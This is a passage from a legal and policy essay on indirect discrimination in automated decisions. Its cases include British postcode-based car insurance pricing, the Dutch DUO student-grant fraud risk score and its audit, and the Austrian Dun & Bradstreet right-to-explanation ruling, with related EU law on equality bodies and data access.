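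An argument in the insurers' favour, independent of these data, is that competition makes large unjustified surcharges unlikely to last. About a hundred firms sell car insurance in Britain, and 64% of policyholders used a price comparison website to arrange their cover in 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Motor Insurance Taskforce* (2025). Insurers as a whole lost money on car insurance in 2022 and 2023. If one insurer overcharged drivers in Luton by £100, a rival could undercut it and still make a profit. But this works only if some rival's model estimates the risk correctly. If every insurer has little data on the same areas, or buys the same misleading data, competition won't correct the price.

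### What each finding would prove

In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Citizens Advice (2024) wrote that there was no suggestion of direct or intentional discrimination. It called the higher prices indirect discrimination and said that insurers could defend them only by explaining and objectively justifying them. Strictly speaking, the prices are indirect discrimination only if insurers have no such justification.

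Under the Act, a claimant first has to show that pricing by postcode puts people of colour at a particular disadvantage compared with others. They do not have to be worse off than white people with the same expected claims. The Court of Justice took a similar view in *CHEZ* when it refused to compare the Roma district only with other districts where tampering was equally common. The regulator's unadjusted figure of £300 for Luton is therefore more relevant at this stage than its adjusted figure of £28, and it helps the claimant.

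The charity's estimate that 26% of people of colour and 2% of white people live in affected areas is close to the form of statistic a court needs, but it is based on eight postcodes. A court would also want to know about the defendant's own prices, and both studies pooled many insurers. Barakov and colleagues found that the precision of their estimate changed when they allowed for differences between firms, which they attributed to different business models and pricing strategies. One insurer may therefore have a large unexplained difference and another none.

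A claimant in Britain would not face an obstacle that defeated Ismar Huskic in *Jyske Finans*. The Equality Act's definition of race includes colour, and a racial group can consist of several smaller ones, so an insurer could not win by arguing that people of colour do not share one ethnic origin.

A driver can also show her own disadvantage more easily than someone refused a bank loan, because she can compare a quote at her own address with one for the same car and driver in a whiter area. However, insurers may suspect fraud if she keeps changing her answers. The government's taskforce on motor insurance considered a proposal to let customers try different answers without that risk, but decided not to intervene in firms' pricing.

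If the claimant gets this far, the insurer has to justify its prices and can use the regulator's adjusted figures to help do so. Matching prices to risk is very likely a legitimate aim. The finding that forecasts account for most of the price gap suggests that insurers pursue that aim rather than simply charging more in minority areas. It doesn't prove that a particular insurer's forecasts are right or that it needed to use postcodes as it did. A claimant could propose less harmful alternatives, such as larger pricing areas or more weight on how the customer drives.

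The taskforce defended pricing by risk because charging one group less means charging others more, and because artificially cheap insurance encourages people to take risks. The first point is right, although the Equality Act sometimes requires people to share a cost, as the ban on pricing by sex does. The second is weak for postcodes, because a careful driver can't lower the rate of car theft in her street. It is much stronger for speeding or mileage.

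The £28 suggests that some disadvantage remains after adjusting for forecast risk, though it neither proves nor rules out discrimination. It should prompt a court to ask the insurer for an explanation. The charge may be justified if it reflects a real cost, but an insurer with no explanation will struggle to discharge its burden of proof on that part of the price. Even a small unexplained part can matter, since a few pounds on each of several hundred thousand policies adds up.

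### Insurers without ethnicity data

Before its study, the FCA asked the major insurers how they knew that their prices didn't discriminate unlawfully. They replied that they don't collect data on race or ethnicity or use it in pricing, and described their other precautions. The FCA saw no sign of illegal pricing in their answers.

The insurers' reply helps them against a claim of direct discrimination, since a model that has never received a customer's ethnicity can't use it openly. But it doesn't settle that claim, because someone who knows an area can choose its postcode for reasons relating to ethnicity without having data on any individual. The reply doesn't answer a claim of indirect discrimination, since nearly every company that faces one could truthfully say the same. Hann and colleagues likewise argue that not collecting the data doesn't free insurers from blame. But a lack of data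 doesn't prove guilt either, since an insurer may know nothing about its customers' ethnicity and still charge prices that match their risk.

Without data on ethnicity, an honest insurer also finds it harder to defend itself. To test whether a postcode stands in for ethnicity, it would have to compare claims in two postcodes separately for white drivers and drivers of colour, which it can't do. It can run the equivalent test on engine size because it can separate men from women. The people who audited Dutch fraud checks on students lacked the same data on ethnicity.

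Cook and Mendes da Costa (2023), in *What to do about discriminatory pricing?*, report why firms are reluctant to collect ethnicity data. Customers might refuse to answer if they thought it would affect their premium, and firms worry about data protection law and their reputation. Firms also fear being the first to test their prices and report a problem, because they may face consequences that competitors who don't test would avoid.

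Insurers could estimate ethnicity instead. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others, and its guidance mentions names and postcodes as possible proxies for ethnicity. A postcode alone can show that prices are higher in minority areas, but two customers in the same postcode would get the same estimate, so the insurer couldn't separate the effect of ethnicity from the effect of place. Names would help because they differ between neighbours, although some guesses would be wrong.

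### After the research note

The taskforce published its final report in the same month as the FCA's research. It concluded that risk largely explained the higher prices. It rejected proposals to limit which risk factors insurers may use or to make insurers publish their pricing models, and it declined to require or fund cheaper insurance for people on low incomes. Reynolds likewise favoured lowering claims costs over new pricing rules as a way to reduce premiums in areas with more minority residents.

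Anne Pardoe, head of policy at Citizens Advice, gave evidence at the 24 June session recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) and followed up with a letter on 6 July. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026), Pardoe agreed that the pricing of risk largely explained the differences but was "disappointed that no action followed" to help people with high insurance costs. The charity had not yet studied insurers' use of AI in detail, but worried that more personalised pricing would widen the gaps.

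Which? wrote to the committee on the same day. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Which? on consumer finance oral evidence follow-up* (2026), it wanted Parliament to restrict the use of factors unrelated to risk. Such a law could affect part of the unexplained £28, but not the much larger part of Luton's gap that insurers attribute to risk. The House of Lords was also looking at the subject. UK Parliament's page for *Regulation of the consumer insurance market* (2026) gives 21 May as the start of that work and lists letters published in September.

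The taskforce did not adopt Citizens Advice's proposal for vouchers to help low-income households pay for car insurance. The vouchers would help people whom the Equality Act does not, since the charity accepted in its 2024 letter that the Act would not apply to higher prices for people on low incomes, because income is not on its closed list. But poverty and protected grounds often overlap. Research commissioned for Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) found that disabled people, lone parents and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to face high premiums or to be unable to afford a car at all, and that people with several protected characteristics were at even higher risk.

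A driver of colour in Luton can therefore ask a court to examine how her insurer uses her postcode. An open list would add little to her claim, since race is already covered. Her difficulty would be getting the insurer's data and answering its evidence on risk. A poor white driver in a mostly white town might pay just as much for the same reasons, but under the Equality Act her insurer would not have to justify charging more because an area is poor.

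## Fraud checks on students in the Netherlands

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score from 2012 to 2023 to look for fraud. It had no evidence for the score comparable to British insurers' evidence that their prices largely follow the claims they expect. Students who live away from their parents get a bigger grant, and some claim it by registering at an address where they don't live. The difference is worth about €2,000 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, and in 2011 the government estimated that this fraud cost tens of millions of euros a year. DUO scored more than 350,000 students. Those with family roots outside Europe were far more likely than others to get a home visit.

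### A score from three characteristics

A computer calculated each student's score, and DUO's staff chose whom to check, starting with the highest scores. An outside firm visited the student's address and sometimes questioned the neighbours. If DUO concluded that the student didn't live there, it reclaimed the extra grant and could add a fine.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces DUO's formula, which is short enough to work out by hand. Students got points for their age and for the distance between their address and their parents', with the most points for young students living close by. DUO added as many as 30 points for some students older than 20, depending partly on how long they had lived away from home. It then multiplied the total by 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels,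 1.0 for higher professional education or 0.8 for university.

| Student | Points for age and distance | Education factor | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, lower vocational, 500 metres from parents | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | Very high |
| Aged 20, lower vocational, 7 km from parents | 65 | 1.2 | 78 | High |
| Aged 20, university, 7 km from parents | 65 | 0.8 | 52 | Medium |
| Aged 22, university, 100 km from parents | 15 | 0.8 | 12 | Very low |

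The two 20-year-olds differ only in their education, but only the vocational student reaches the 60 points that counted as high risk. If DUO didn't know where the parents lived, the score was zero. DUO often lacked this information for refugees and other migrants, so the formula kept some of them off the top of the list.

People chose DUO's criteria and points, and the system used no machine learning. Distance was probably included because a student who fakes an address is likely to borrow one from a friend or relative nearby. Holstege and colleagues cite the chair of the Dutch data protection authority, who warned that discriminatory rules of this kind were "around every corner" in government agencies.

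Two of the three criteria, type of education and distance from the parents' home, were clearly proxies for a non-European background, meaning that the student or a parent comes from outside Europe. The figures are in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms. In 2014, the last year in which all types of students could start receiving the grant, 63% of students in lower vocational education had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The share was 42% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Students over 24 were the most likely to have a non-European background, but DUO gave more points to young students, so the age criterion partly offset the other two.

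Combining the clues revealed less about origin than in the invented example of the electricity deposit. In lower vocational education, 57.5% of the students living within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background, compared with 53.5% of those living far away, so distance added little information about these students' origin. Both figures are well below the 90% in the deposit example and the exact correspondence that British courts require for direct discrimination by proxy.

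### From a survey of lawyers to an apology

In June 2023 three Dutch news organisations published a survey of lawyers who had defended students accused of grant fraud. The 32 lawyers who shared information, out of 70 approached, had handled 376 court cases. The student had a migration background in 367 of these cases (98%), according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*.

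The 98% figure covers only students who ended up in court, not everyone DUO checked. The lawyers also judged their clients' backgrounds themselves, and those with many clients who had a migration background may have been keener to answer the survey. But these weaknesses can hardly explain such a high figure, since only 28% of all recipients in 2014 and 53% of the vocational students in 2019 had a migration background, European or not.

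DUO replied that it didn't know students' backgrounds and didn't use them to decide whom to check, as DutchNews.nl (2023) reported. British insurers gave their regulator a similar answer. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, immediately stopped the use of the risk score, told DUO to check a random sample instead, and commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate.

PwC had no data on individual students' origin either, so it used postcode figures, much as the British regulator used census areas. PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin more often than the risk score would predict. Because this comparison takes the score as given, it leaves out any disadvantage that the score itself caused. Despite this gap, the finding led the minister to acknowledge indirect discrimination and apologise on 1 March 2024.

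PwC also found that some people had known about the bias much earlier. In 2010, while DUO was still testing the method, its staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits, and nobody changed the model as a result. A few years later, DUO noticed some bias in the outside inspectors' reports and apparently did nothing about that either. Holstege and colleagues write that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years, which is true of the public but not of everyone inside the system.

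The remark about surnames also raises a legal problem. If staff picked students because their names sounded foreign, this would be direct discrimination under the reasoning in *CHEZ*, but the government referred only to indirect discrimination in its apology and later letters.

### Disparities at each stage

After PwC's report, better data became available. DUO had sent details of more than 300,000 students to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which has records of where people and their parents were born. In May 2024 the office returned totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit used these totals to follow the students through the process. The table gives the share with a non-European background at each stage. (The 39% for all recipients in 2019 is calculated from the audit's other figures.)

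| Stage | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 22% | 39% |
| High risk score | 36% | 38% |
| Selected for a check | 63% | 69% |
| Visited and cleared | 46% | 59% |
| Found to have misused the grant | 86% | 76% |
| Objected to DUO's decision | 85% | 79% |

In 2014, students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high score, and 6.2 times as likely to face a check. They were also three times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so the objection procedure did not add to the disparity.

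Most of the disparity arose when DUO's staff selected students after the computer had assigned risk scores. Among students with a high score, staff selected roughly one in nine of those with a non-European background and one in fifty of those of Dutch origin. Of all the students they selected, 63% had a non-European background. That share would have been about 32% if staff had picked at random within the high, low and unknown risk groups, and about 38% if all the high-risk students they selected had come from the top category.

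The figures for 2019 support the same conclusion. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high score, because DUO didn't know where many of their parents lived. They were still 3.6 times as likely to face a check.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but this is weak reassurance because it did not investigate what caused the disparity in their choices. DUO's work instructions could explain part of the disparity. Staff skipped student houses, and checked whether the student lived with relatives and how many people shared the home. They also looked at students' social media, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*. Gülsüm Çekiç, a lawyer who defended several students, pointed out that students from ethnic minorities are more likely to live with a brother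 or an aunt. An official who treats that living arrangement as suspicious is using a proxy, as the formula did.

### Were the checks accurate?

DUO's best defence would have been that it sent inspectors where the fraud was, and some of the figures seem to support this. The audit's totals imply that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background in 2014 ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to other students. In 2019 the shares were about half and a third, respectively.

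Algorithm Audit attributes the many findings against students with a non-European background largely to excessive checking. That can explain the number of findings, but not why a larger share of visits to these students produced one. If excessive checking were the only cause, we would expect a smaller share, because staff would have had to visit students who seemed less suspicious.

Misuse may really have been more common among the students whom DUO selected from this group, or inspectors and DUO may have been quicker to find against them. DUO only had to show that misuse was probable, sometimes from a few talks with neighbours, while the student needed hard evidence to refute it. Students won a quarter of the nearly 1,500 cases that went to court. Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits were biased, and DUO's random samples were too small to compare misuse between the groups,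 so nobody knows whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often than others.

The random samples, from 2014 and 2017, were more useful for testing the criteria. *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter that the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) sent to parliament in November 2024, gives the results. Neither age nor type of education predicted misuse well enough. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. None of the three criteria had proven value for vocational students, the only students who could start receiving the grant between 2015 and 2023.

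This left DUO without an objective justification. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, but a criterion that doesn't predict fraud is not an appropriate means of catching it. DUO used its score for more than a decade without ever validating it, whereas Dazure had expert evidence for its postcode pricing.

The Dutch data protection authority also found in November 2024 that the criteria had no objective justification. According to DataGuidance, the authority found that DUO had based them on "experience and common sense". It therefore held that DUO had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

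### Searching for disadvantaged groups without data on origin

Not every auditor can get figures from a national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, tested whether a computer program could have detected the problem without any data on origin. They gave it each student's type of education, age group and distance from parents, and whether the student had a high risk score. The program then sorts students into clusters:

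1. It starts with all students in one cluster.
2. It picks the cluster with the most even mix of high-risk and other students.
3. It splits that cluster in two, grouping students who have as many characteristics in common as possible.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until another split would make a cluster too small.

A statistical test then checks whether the share of high-risk students in a cluster differs from the share outside it by more than chance would explain. The program looks for groups with different outcomes, so it will find some even in random data. The researchers therefore build the clusters from 80% of the students and run the test on the other 20%. In a simulation without real differences, clusters seemed to differ in the data used to build them, but not in new data.

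They also make the test stricter when there are more clusters. With three clusters and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the risk of at least one false alarm would be about 14% if the tests were independent. Dividing the 5% by three brings the overall risk back to about 5%.

For 2014, the researchers left out students whose distance from their parents was unknown. The program sorted the remaining 214,599 into three clusters.

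| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in risk were far too large to be due to chance. The last column uses totals from Statistics Netherlands, which the researchers used only afterwards, to check whether the clusters matched the group that DUO had disadvantaged. In the 2019 data, the program found two clusters with a similar pattern.

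This is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who read DUO's formula could see that it gave more points to vocational students and to those living near their parents. The method should be more useful for a complicated model that nobody can read. Here it also examined only the score, so it could not detect the much larger disparity that arose when staff chose whom to visit.

Without the official totals, an auditor would have had only a cluster of mostly vocational students who lived near their parents. A Dutch auditor might well suspect a link with migration, but that suspicion would not amount to a prima facie case. Holstege and colleagues accept that their method cannot establish discrimination by itself and offer it as a starting point for human experts. A cluster may not correspond to any protected group, as in the second version of the electricity deposit. Even if it does, the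 organisation may have a good reason for treating its members differently.

### Legal limits on collecting data on ethnicity

Because of the GDPR, DUO did not collect data on students' origin, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not in this category, so discrimination on those grounds is easier to audit. The restriction is meant to prevent misuse, since a fraud department that records ethnicity could also use it to decide whom to investigate.

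The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only as far as is "strictly necessary". Holstege and colleagues note that lawyers are still unsure how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. The exception would probably not have helped DUO, because the Act's preamble says that the definition of an AI system should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A simple scoring table can therefore fall outside the exception, even though it can discriminate as badly as a complicated model.

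But data protection law does not explain why DUO went so long without an audit. DUO could presumably have asked Statistics Netherlands for totals years earlier, without learning the origin of any individual student. A researcher can't use such totals to find out why staff selected a particular student, or to adjust for anything Statistics Netherlands did not tabulate, but they were enough to reveal a sixfold difference in the chance of a check. An insurer could test its postcode prices the same way if a statistics office agreed to match its customers to official records.

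### Repayment and compensation

In October 2024 a court in the province of Overijssel annulled DUO's decision against one student. It held that the selection was indirectly discriminatory, so DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, and that there was no other evidence. The following month, the new education minister, Eppo Bruins, announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012. This covered about 10,000 students and would cost €61 million, or roughly €6,000 each. The minister accepted that some of the money would go to people who had cheated.

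In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for the harm that the decisions had caused. The Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) sets out the scheme:

- About 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty will get an offer of €500.
- About 10,000 students who had a penalty will get an offer of €2,000 plus interest. They can ask for an individual assessment instead, but they then have to prove their losses and may end up with less.
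- Up to 4,000 students whom DUO visited during trials from 2009 to 2012 have to come forward themselves, because DUO does not have complete records of them.

The scheme is expected to cost €80 million and run until 2030. About half of the money is for administration, including €4 million for independent legal help. If everyone in the first two groups accepted the fixed offer, the payments would come to about €26 million before interest, which is less than the cost of administering them.

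The payments do not depend on the student's origin. A vocational student of Dutch origin whom DUO fined gets the same offer as anyone else, even though their only complaint might be the extra points for vocational education.

DUO has continued to check students at random. It is also preparing a new risk score, but the Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that DUO does not have enough clean data on past checks to validate one. Random checks should gradually provide this data. In a trial, DUO asked randomly chosen students to send proof of where they lived, such as a rental contract, and a large share did so.

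A Dutch state commission went further in 2026 and advised public bodies to stop using data-driven profiling, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. Stopping would remove the risk that a formula introduces new proxies, but officials could still use their own proxies if they chose whom to visit. Purely random home visits disturb many honest students for each case of fraud they uncover, so the ministry has some reason to look for a better score.

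### Ten years under open equality clauses

Throughout this period, DUO was subject to equality clauses that do not depend on a closed list. Article 1 of the Dutch Constitution forbids discrimination on several named grounds and "on any other grounds whatsoever". Article 14 of the European Convention also has a semi-closed list. The Netherlands has ratified Protocol No. 12, so the Convention's ban on discrimination covers legal rights such as a student grant.

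The Dutch Equal Treatment Act has a closed list of protected grounds. The government confirmed in written answers to parliament that the list does not include type of education (Tweede Kamer, *opleidingsniveau als risico-indicator voor fraude*, 2024). The government had asked the national human rights institute for advice on adding this ground.

Closed lists do not seem to have been the main obstacle, since the more flexible clauses did not help anyone stop DUO sooner. About 6,000 students appealed to DUO against its decisions, and nearly 1,500 cases went to court. But a student in such a case had to argue about whether she lived at a particular address, and she had no way of knowing whom else DUO had visited. The ministry later accepted that students could not have raised the discrimination earlier, because it came to light only through the work of PwC and Algorithm Audit. Even the first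 public evidence appeared only when journalists compared hundreds of cases.

Once the figures existed, the closed list did not prevent the main complaint, because it covers ethnic origin. The list mattered only for students who wanted to complain about the use of vocational education itself.

An open clause could still have made the case against DUO easier to prove. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), Aleid Wolfsen, the chair of the data protection authority, said that any unjustified distinction between people is discrimination, even if it doesn't concern a familiar ground such as origin or religion. On that view, DUO had to justify giving vocational students extra points, whatever the students' origin. A regulator could have asked DUO for its evidence in 2012 and found, without any data on migration, that it had none.

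The authority reached its finding only after the journalists, PwC and Algorithm Audit had published theirs. An open rule reduces what a regulator has to prove, but someone still has to investigate. With a right to an explanation, a student might have learned about the three criteria, but not about the other students on the list.

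## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's ability to pay. CK knew that a score had counted against her, and she asked how the company had calculated it. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that she has a right to an explanation. This right covers only her own score, so it could help her find a proxy but would not show her whether the proxy harms a protected group.

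### What the company had to tell CK

Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information, and the company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain her score.

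That ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that CK already had enough information, although the company had given her nothing more. She sued again. The information showed that her credit standing was very good, which made little sense because the operator had turned her down as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. To check that this information was true, CK would also need to see how the company had scored other people by the same rule. According to Richard de la Tour's advisory opinion to the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases.

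In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU gave CK only part of this. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. It can't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse. Sending her the formula or describing every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Richard de la Tour also wanted companies to describe how they weight their criteria, but the Court did not expressly require that.

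This leaves companies some room to choose what they explain. Dun & Bradstreet might tell CK that she would have passed if she had been ten years older, without mentioning that a different address would also have been enough. It is unclear whether a company has to go through every input in this way.

If the company thinks that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much CK may see. The Court held that an Austrian rule generally denying people access that would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A judge may therefore see the formula even if CK never does, but the judge's task is to decide what to disclose, and nobody has asked for a test of whether the formula discriminates.

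Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of the method would probably not be enough and that the explanation must deal with the individual case. It also warned that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

### Who can ask for an explanation

The right applies to decisions that are fully automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. A credit agency then can't rely on the argument that it only calculates the score and the phone operator makes the decision.

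Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since read the right narrowly. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a lower court thought the right applied because such a score could lead the company to refuse payment by instalments or invoice. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in June because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific automated decision about him (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). Someone who only suspects that a score has harmed her may therefore have to identify the decision before she can find out how it was made.

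The right to an explanation works best when the refusal is obvious. One customer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it within about a minute, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The data protection authority found that no human had been involved. noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy campaign group, reported that the authority declared the scoring unlawful, barred KSV1870 from repeating it without the customer's consent, and ordered both companies to explain their decisions. The customer did not have to show that the score disadvantaged any group.

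### What an explanation reveals about a proxy

If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that a man with otherwise identical data would have passed, she would have strong evidence of direct sex discrimination without needing statistics. If she learned that an older applicant would have passed, she would have equally clear evidence of unequal treatment but no claim under the EU directives, which cover age discrimination only at work.

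An address is harder to interpret. Suppose she learns that she would have passed if she had lived in district B instead of district A. The table shows two invented cities where this explanation would be true. In both, 1,000 people from each district apply for a contract, and the operator refuses 30% of those from A and 10% of those from B.

| | City 1 | City 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority applicants in district A | 600 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 |
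| Ethnic minority applicants in district B | 100 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 |
| Minority applicants refused | 190 of 700 (27%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Other applicants refused | 210 of 1,300 (16%) | 260 of 1,300 (20%) |

In the first city, CK has part of what she needs for a claim of indirect ethnic discrimination. In the second, the operator treats people in district A worse, but the two ethnic groups fare equally well. She can't tell from the explanation which of the two cities she lives in.

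The 25 comparable cases would not help her much. In the first city, a typical sample of 25 would contain about nine minority applicants and sixteen others, and the operator would refuse two or three from each group. Nobody could prove a pattern from that, even if the files recorded ethnicity.

The explanation would still save her a lot of work, because she would know which criterion to investigate. If the only criterion is an address, she could look up the ethnic make-up of the two districts in official statistics, as the Dutch equality body did in effect when it considered Dazure's use of postcodes. This doesn't work for a model that combines hundreds of inputs, since no official statistics describe the people it selects.

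### Pooling thousands of requests

People can get around some of these limits by pooling the data they each receive. For noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025), 2,440 people asked another Austrian credit agency, CRIF, for their data and received more than 28,000 scores. Women averaged 547 points and men 522. The average was 523 in Vienna and 530 in Austria outside Vienna, Graz and Linz. Scores rose by about 2.6 points for each year of age.

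These figures have weaknesses. The participants were volunteers, and with more than eleven scores per person, 28,000 scores are much less informative than scores for 28,000 people. The difference between men and women could also partly reflect differences in their ages or addresses. In the same report, noyb describes age as apparently the greatest influence but quotes its chair, Max Schrems, as saying that age and gender matter little compared with address. The averages fit the first view better, because a ten-year age difference corresponds to about 26 points, while the gap between Vienna and the rest of the country is only 7. But scores also vary a lot within cities, so address may matter more at street level.

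Even so, no single customer could have found a 25-point gap between men and women. In *Secret scoring join CRIF class action now*, noyb claims that CRIF has no financial information on about 90% of the people in its database and scores them from address, gender and age. If that is right, men with lower scores could argue that CRIF uses a protected ground directly. To look for ethnic discrimination, noyb could ask participants to state their ethnic origin.

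Companies may resist organised access requests. In March 2026 the CJEU held that a company may refuse an access request as abusive if the person's sole purpose is to seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. People who want to check for discrimination have another purpose, but a company could still make this objection against a campaign that leads to a lawsuit. noyb applied for an injunction against CRIF in June 2026 and plans a class action that it expects to yield around €500 per person if it succeeds.

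That lawsuit is about data protection, and it could remove a proxy without anyone having to prove discrimination. Austria's Supreme Court has ruled that credit agencies may not collect data from address publishers that hold it for marketing, according to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026). Agencies that lose those addresses can't use them to score people, but a phone operator gets the address from the customer and could still build its own score.

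### Meister and the employer's silence

Non-discrimination law gave victims much less help when Galina Meister went to court. Meister, a Russian national born in 1961, had an engineering degree that Germany recognised. She applied twice to the company Speech Design for a job as an experienced software developer. It rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected discrimination because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person who got the job, to show that she was better qualified.

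In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the CJEU held that EU law did not entitle Meister, a rejected job applicant, to see the file on any person hired, or even to know whether the company had hired anyone. But the Court also held that a refusal to give any access to information can count towards a prima facie case of discrimination. The German court could also consider that Speech Design didn't dispute her expertise yet had not invited her to an interview.

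An employer's silence is weak evidence of discrimination by itself, because an employer that never gives reasons treats all rejected applicants alike. It is stronger evidence when the law requires an answer. If a program had rejected Meister without human involvement, she could now demand an explanation under the GDPR, and a refusal would both breach that law and support her claim. She would still have no general right to see the successful applicant's file.

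The two judgments together may be less useful against a more careful company. In *Meister*, the employer had apparently refused all access. A credit agency that clearly explains each customer's own score but withholds its results for whole groups can argue that it has disclosed everything it was required to. A judge might still draw an inference from its refusal to release the group figures, especially if the agency could easily calculate them, but *Meister* does not require this.

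### Why victims may not notice

CK and Meister both knew that someone had rejected them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that many victims of automated discrimination will not know even that. An applicant may suspect discrimination when a prejudiced employer makes a remark or treats them coldly, but an algorithm gives no such signs. It may also sort people into groups that nobody recognises, such as the drivers in the electricity example, so their members don't know that they have anything in common. The law has relied on victims' intuition to bring cases to court, and Wachter and colleagues think that this no longer works.

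*Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Kgomosotho, 2025) describes a February 2025 decision in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's advertising algorithm discriminated against women. Women made up 85–97% of the users who saw advertisements for secretaries, while men made up 96% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics. A woman who never saw the mechanic's job had not been refused anything, so she had no reason to complain or ask for an explanation. Two campaign organisations brought the case. Sex is on the closed list of protected grounds, so the list did not prevent the claim.

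The contrast with human discrimination is easy to exaggerate. Speech Design gave Meister neither a reason nor an interview, so she had little evidence either. Algorithms are also easier to test in some ways. Researchers could send Italian insurers thousands of quote requests for invented drivers, but no employer would judge the same application thousands of times. The argument is still persuasive about who has to detect discrimination, because an individual customer can't run such a test. The evidence has to come from researchers, campaigners or regulators.

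Wachter and colleagues propose a standard statistic for this purpose, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the first invented city, minority applicants are 48% of those refused and 32% of those accepted, a disparity of 16 percentage points.

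The result depends on which factors the analyst treats as relevant. If the analyst compares only people from the same district, the disparity disappears, because minority applicants make up 60% of both the refused and the accepted in district A, and 10% of both in district B. The district is the suspected proxy, so adjusting for it hides its effect. Adjusting for unpaid bills would make more sense. Wachter and colleagues want to standardise the evidence and leave judgments like this to the courts. That seems right, but a company that reports no disparity should have to disclose what it adjusted for.

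### What equality bodies can demand

Equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination and promote equal treatment, are well placed to collect such evidence. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) sets minimum standards for them, and a companion directive does the same for equality between women and men at work. Member states must let equality bodies investigate possible discrimination and give them access to the information and documents needed to establish it. An equality body could therefore ask a credit agency for its results by district or by sex, which CK could not do.

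A state can choose to let its equality body issue only non-binding opinions, so the body's findings may have limited force. Equality bodies must also be able to take part in court proceedings, but a state can choose whether they may sue in their own name, sue on behalf of victims, or only support victims who have already sued. The last option is of little use against discrimination that nobody has noticed, because no victim will have sued over it.

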